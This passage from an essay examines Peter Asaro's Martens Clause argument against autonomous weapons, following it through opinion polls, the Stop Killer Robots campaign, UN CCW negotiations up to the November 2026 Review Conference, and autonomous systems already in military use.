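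Kowalczewska and Kijewska's more practical suggestion is parliamentary technology assessment. Specialist bodies already advise many European parliaments on the social effects of new technology, and some include ordinary citizens in the discussion alongside experts. Such a body could explain autonomous weapons to a varied group of people, hear arguments on both sides and record which objections survived. This would largely overcome the problem of uninformed answers. They admit that the method works fully only in democracies. It would leave out most of the people of China, where the Ipsos poll found considerable support for the weapons.

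The objection that conscience is indeterminate therefore has some force whether conscience is judged by polls or by deliberation. Polls include a wide range of people, but their answers mix moral conviction with fear and guesswork. Deliberation produces better reasons, but its result may depend on who takes part.

Asaro replied in April 2015, when Horowitz presented his results to diplomats in Geneva. In a statement for ICRAC, *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting*, he agreed that public opinion is not public conscience, since majorities often want unjust things. He said that the moral principles beneath opinions, such as human rights, human dignity and respect for the law, stay the same even though the opinions may shift. On this view, polls count as evidence only if they show a connection to those values. He suggested that Horowitz had confused people's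 views on autonomous weapons with their wish to protect their own troops, and he advised delegates to also consult legal and ethical experts and their own consciences.

This reply deals well with the experiments on military need. But if the principles hold whatever people think, the public's agreement adds little to them, and Asaro must still defend the duty from his 2012 article on its merits. If a government rejects that duty, calling it a dictate of conscience would give the government no further reason to accept it.

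Asaro could reply more modestly by returning to *jus nascendi*. We should expect uncertain support for a norm that is still forming, and Horowitz's "too early" is compatible with a conscience that is taking shape. Asaro could then say that a substantial number of people already regard human control as a duty, and that governments should take this seriously in negotiations. The 34% in the Open Roboethics poll gives him some support. But he would have to weaken his third step, because a view held by about a third of a small sample does not amount to public condemnation.

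Researchers could get better evidence by telling people in many countries that an autonomous weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers, letting them hear the arguments, and asking those who still object to explain why. If most people still said that a human must decide, Asaro would have good evidence for the duty he describes. The results on error rates suggest that many people, at least in the United States, would not say this.

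## The argument in the campaign and at the United Nations

Campaigners were pressing for a ban before most of these surveys existed. In October 2012 ICRAC, the committee Asaro had co-founded, met in New York with Human Rights Watch and other non-governmental organisations to form what is now Stop Killer Robots. The coalition launched in London in April 2013 and demanded a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch brought experience from the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, and ICRAC brought roboticists, philosophers and other academics who could explain the technology to diplomats. In October 2013 ICRAC published a call for a ban that more than 270 computer scientists, engineers and other experts had signed.

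### Who took the clause from whom

Asaro helped build the campaign, but it did not get the Martens Clause from his chapter. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic had already used the clause in *Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report. They observed that the idea of machines killing without supervision shocked many people, and said states should consider this when deciding what public conscience dictates.

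Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, invoked the Martens Clause in an April 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He called it a binding rule that demands humanity in armed conflict, and warned that removing people from the decision to kill "risks taking humanity out of the loop". Heyns asked for less than the campaign did. He wanted each state to suspend the testing, production, transfer and use of these weapons until governments had agreed on a legal framework. His report came three years before Asaro's chapter. Lawyers who work on weapons know the clause well, so the most likely explanation is that several people used it independently.

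Asaro's influence is easier to document in *Heed the Call*, the 2018 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic, which bases its whole case on the clause. The report argues that the clause applies because no specific law covers autonomous weapons, and that the weapons fail to meet both the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. It cites Asaro on what the clause requires of states, what public conscience means and where to look for it.

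Much of the rest of the report's argument is Human Rights Watch's own. Besides the argument from dignity, Human Rights Watch argues that humane treatment depends on compassion, which gives soldiers a reason to hold their fire and which a machine cannot feel. This argument is incomplete, because a machine doesn't feel rage or panic either, and both have led soldiers to kill people they should have spared. Human Rights Watch also relies on opinion polls, which Asaro distrusts. It quotes his definition of conscience but then counts every poll respondent who opposed the weapons, whatever their reason.

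### How governments and the Red Cross used it

By the time *Heed the Call* appeared, 26 states had called for a ban, and some had invoked the Martens Clause at the Geneva talks. Brazil called it a "keystone" of humanitarian law that protects people when technology develops faster than treaties. The African Group, representing the continent's governments, said in April 2018 that giving up control to machines was "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience". The Holy See similarly argued that a machine can never be a morally responsible subject and that no program can replace human judgement about a life.

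These statements support Asaro's argument better than the polls do. The African Group and the Holy See objected to handing the decision to a machine at all, so more accurate sensors would not satisfy them. But few of the governments that made such statements were close to having the weapons, so most gave up little by condemning them.

Russia, the country Martens represented in 1899, took the opposite side. It argued in its papers for the talks that humanity and public conscience could not by themselves justify restricting or banning a type of weapon, though it did not deny that they matter. Its position was close to the American objection of 2015, but Russia also denied that conscience was reason enough for a new ban.

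The ICRC moved more slowly than the campaign. In a 2018 paper on ethics for the Geneva talks, it treated the Martens Clause as a link between moral concerns and the law, and concluded that people must keep enough control over the use of force to remain morally responsible for it. It did not propose a treaty until May 2021, when it recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people, and restricting the rest.

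The ICRC's more recent arguments rely less on conscience. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) still supported a ban on weapons that target people, but mainly for practical reasons. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also feared that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire them. The paper mentions ethical concerns but not the Martens Clause. A diplomat may accept this case without being convinced that machines lack the moral standing to kill. But Asaro warned in 2012 that practical arguments like these weaken as the machines improve.

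### From a ban to a treaty in two parts

The campaign also changed its demand. The phrase "fully autonomous weapons" had been useful for attracting attention, but governments could avoid the demand by defining "autonomous" narrowly. British military doctrine, for example, reserved the term for systems that could understand a commander's higher intent. No such system existed, so Britain could say it had no plans to build one while continuing to automate its weapons. The phrase could also be read too broadly, to include the guns that ships have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles automatically, which few people wanted to outlaw.

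In November 2019 the campaign published its key elements for a treaty. The treaty would establish a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. It would prohibit weapons that cannot be used with such control and weapons that use sensors to target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, under rules on where, for how long and against what an operator may use them.

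The South Korean sentry gun would be illegal if it fired on people without human approval, as it would be under a simple ban. A ship's missile defence would be lawful within limits. This deals with much of the complaint that the category is too broad and keeps the norm that Asaro says is emerging, but it makes that norm less strict. In 2012 he required direct human control when a system chooses a target or attacks it. Under a treaty of this kind, a commander could control some weapons beforehand by setting the area, the time and the type of target, and then let the machine choose among the objects it finds there.

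### What reached the draft text

Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has carried on the Geneva talks about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). From 2024 it worked on a single draft, revised after each round. The 18 December version of this draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes the Martens Clause as its fifth general principle. The wording is almost exactly that of the CCW's preamble, including "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

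The draft's prohibitions do not depend on it, however. They cover autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law, all of which existing law already forbids. The draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that attacks are lawful. Asaro instead values human control because he thinks a person owes it to the people who may die. A sentry gun that reliably distinguished soldiers from farmers could be legal under this draft if someone had set suitable limits on it.

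The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after substantial cuts. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had explained one round of cuts the day before, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript. He said he had dropped a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, because some delegations thought "shall" implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. He did not list the Martens paragraph among his changes, and the numbering of the paragraphs around it stayed the same through the last day, so it probably remained in the final report.

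Türkiye joined the consensus but attached conditions that matter for *jus nascendi*. According to a United Nations transcript of the closing day, its delegate said that the text created no new obligations, its references to human judgement set no standard beyond existing law, and accepting it did not mean accepting its rules as settled custom. She added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. Asaro could cite the text as evidence that governments are coming to agree on human control, but at least one state put on record that it accepted no new legal duty.

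The wider United Nations membership has been more supportive. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that set up further consultations on the weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Resolutions against nuclear weapons also passed by large majorities, but they did not produce a ban under customary international law. The 2024 resolution also called for less than those did, since a government could vote for more talks without believing that autonomous weapons should be illegal.

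### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members review the treaty about every five years, and supporters of new law had made the Seventh Review Conference their deadline. In 2023, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC had asked for a treaty by 2026. In its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft and then start negotiations. It wanted a ban on weapons that target people, but said this could wait until the negotiations. Like the ICRC's paper, the statement does not mention the Martens Clause.

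Nor did the main governments when they set out their positions at a preparatory meeting in September. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria said that another mandate only to discuss the subject would solve nothing, and asked for a mandate to negotiate. Russia saw no convincing argument for "preventive" restrictions and thought the weapons could reduce the harm of war. Britain and China each wanted a new mandate that everyone could accept, but neither said it should lead to a treaty. The governments were now arguing about procedure and whether existing law was adequate, and an appeal to conscience would not have settled either question.

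The conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, and by the middle of the week the campaign had published the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such an instrument, as Reuters reported in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the final session ran until after four on Saturday morning.

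Under the consensus rule, any of the 128 member states could block the outcome, so the 98 had to accept whatever the opponents would tolerate. The members gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. That question divides governments most, and their positions on it had changed very little in three years of drafting. The members had also left it open in the previous mandate in 2023, when they told the experts to write elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature".

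Reactions to the deal depended on what people had hoped for. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called it a significant achievement for a divided world, and one diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that it "could have been much worse". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". In early December its law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which called for a return to a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the experts' draft did not include.

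Supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should prepare for this. A willing majority could then adopt the prohibitions it wanted and cite the Martens Clause as its reason. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out, as they have with both earlier treaties. Asaro would still see some value in such a treaty, but it would be a poor substitute for restraint by the armies most likely to field the weapons.

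### Autonomy already in use

In August 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots stated in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* that armies were deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. How far this is true depends on which of a weapon's functions must be autonomous for it to count as an autonomous weapon.

The best-documented function is guidance in the last stretch of a drone's flight. A Ukrainian or Russian pilot picks a target on a screen, and software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that this could raise the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Because a person has chosen the target, these drones are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. But once an army has software that can follow a tank,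 letting it search for one is only a further step, and armies are reluctant to rule that step out because of figures like Bondar's.

Some weapons already select and attack targets without human approval. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, flies over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives into a radar it detects. It attacks equipment, but may also kill the radar's crew.

There is less evidence of machines choosing people as targets. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2, a small attack drone that the panel said could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that the drone was working autonomously at the time or that it killed anyone. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had struck Russian vehicles without an operator's involvement, but a manufacturer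 has an interest in saying so. By November 2026, according to the Associated Press, activists themselves described such strikes as select instances and not yet a widespread rollout.

With other systems, a person still makes the decision, but very quickly. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about twenty seconds approving a target. Lavender is not a weapon, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it, but such brief approval is close to what the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" was supposed to exclude.

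A ban adopted now would therefore come too late to pre-empt weapons that hunt radars, but it could still pre-empt those that hunt people. Asaro calls for law before autonomous weapons come into general use, which is less demanding than requiring it before they exist. On the available evidence, states could still achieve this, though two more years of talks make it less likely.

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, political scientists at the University of Southern Denmark, think it is a mistake to look for norms mainly in the conference room. In a 2018 article and a 2022 book, they argue that armies also create norms, or shared ideas about what is appropriate, by designing, testing and using weapons. Such a norm can form without an announcement or a vote, as officers get used to a way of working and later treat it as the standard.

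Bode and Huelss's main example is air defence. As missiles became faster, armies automated how they detected, tracked and finally engaged targets, and the operator's job shrank to watching a screen and intervening if something looked wrong. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In the British case, the system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and the crew had about a minute to override the classification. Bode and Huelss say that states came to accept this limited human role without debating it. Delegations in Geneva have often wanted to exempt existing air defences from any new rules, which keeps the practice from being debated there too.

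This is a serious problem for the claim that a norm of meaningful human control is emerging. If Bode and Huelss are right, two norms have been forming at once, and the one that accepts less control began forming several decades earlier. But a habit among armies is not yet customary law. Air defences mostly shoot at missiles and aircraft, so people who accept them have not necessarily accepted a machine that chooses which person to kill. Still, if such machines become routine in Ukraine or elsewhere before 2028, negotiators will have to persuade armies to give up something they already rely on.
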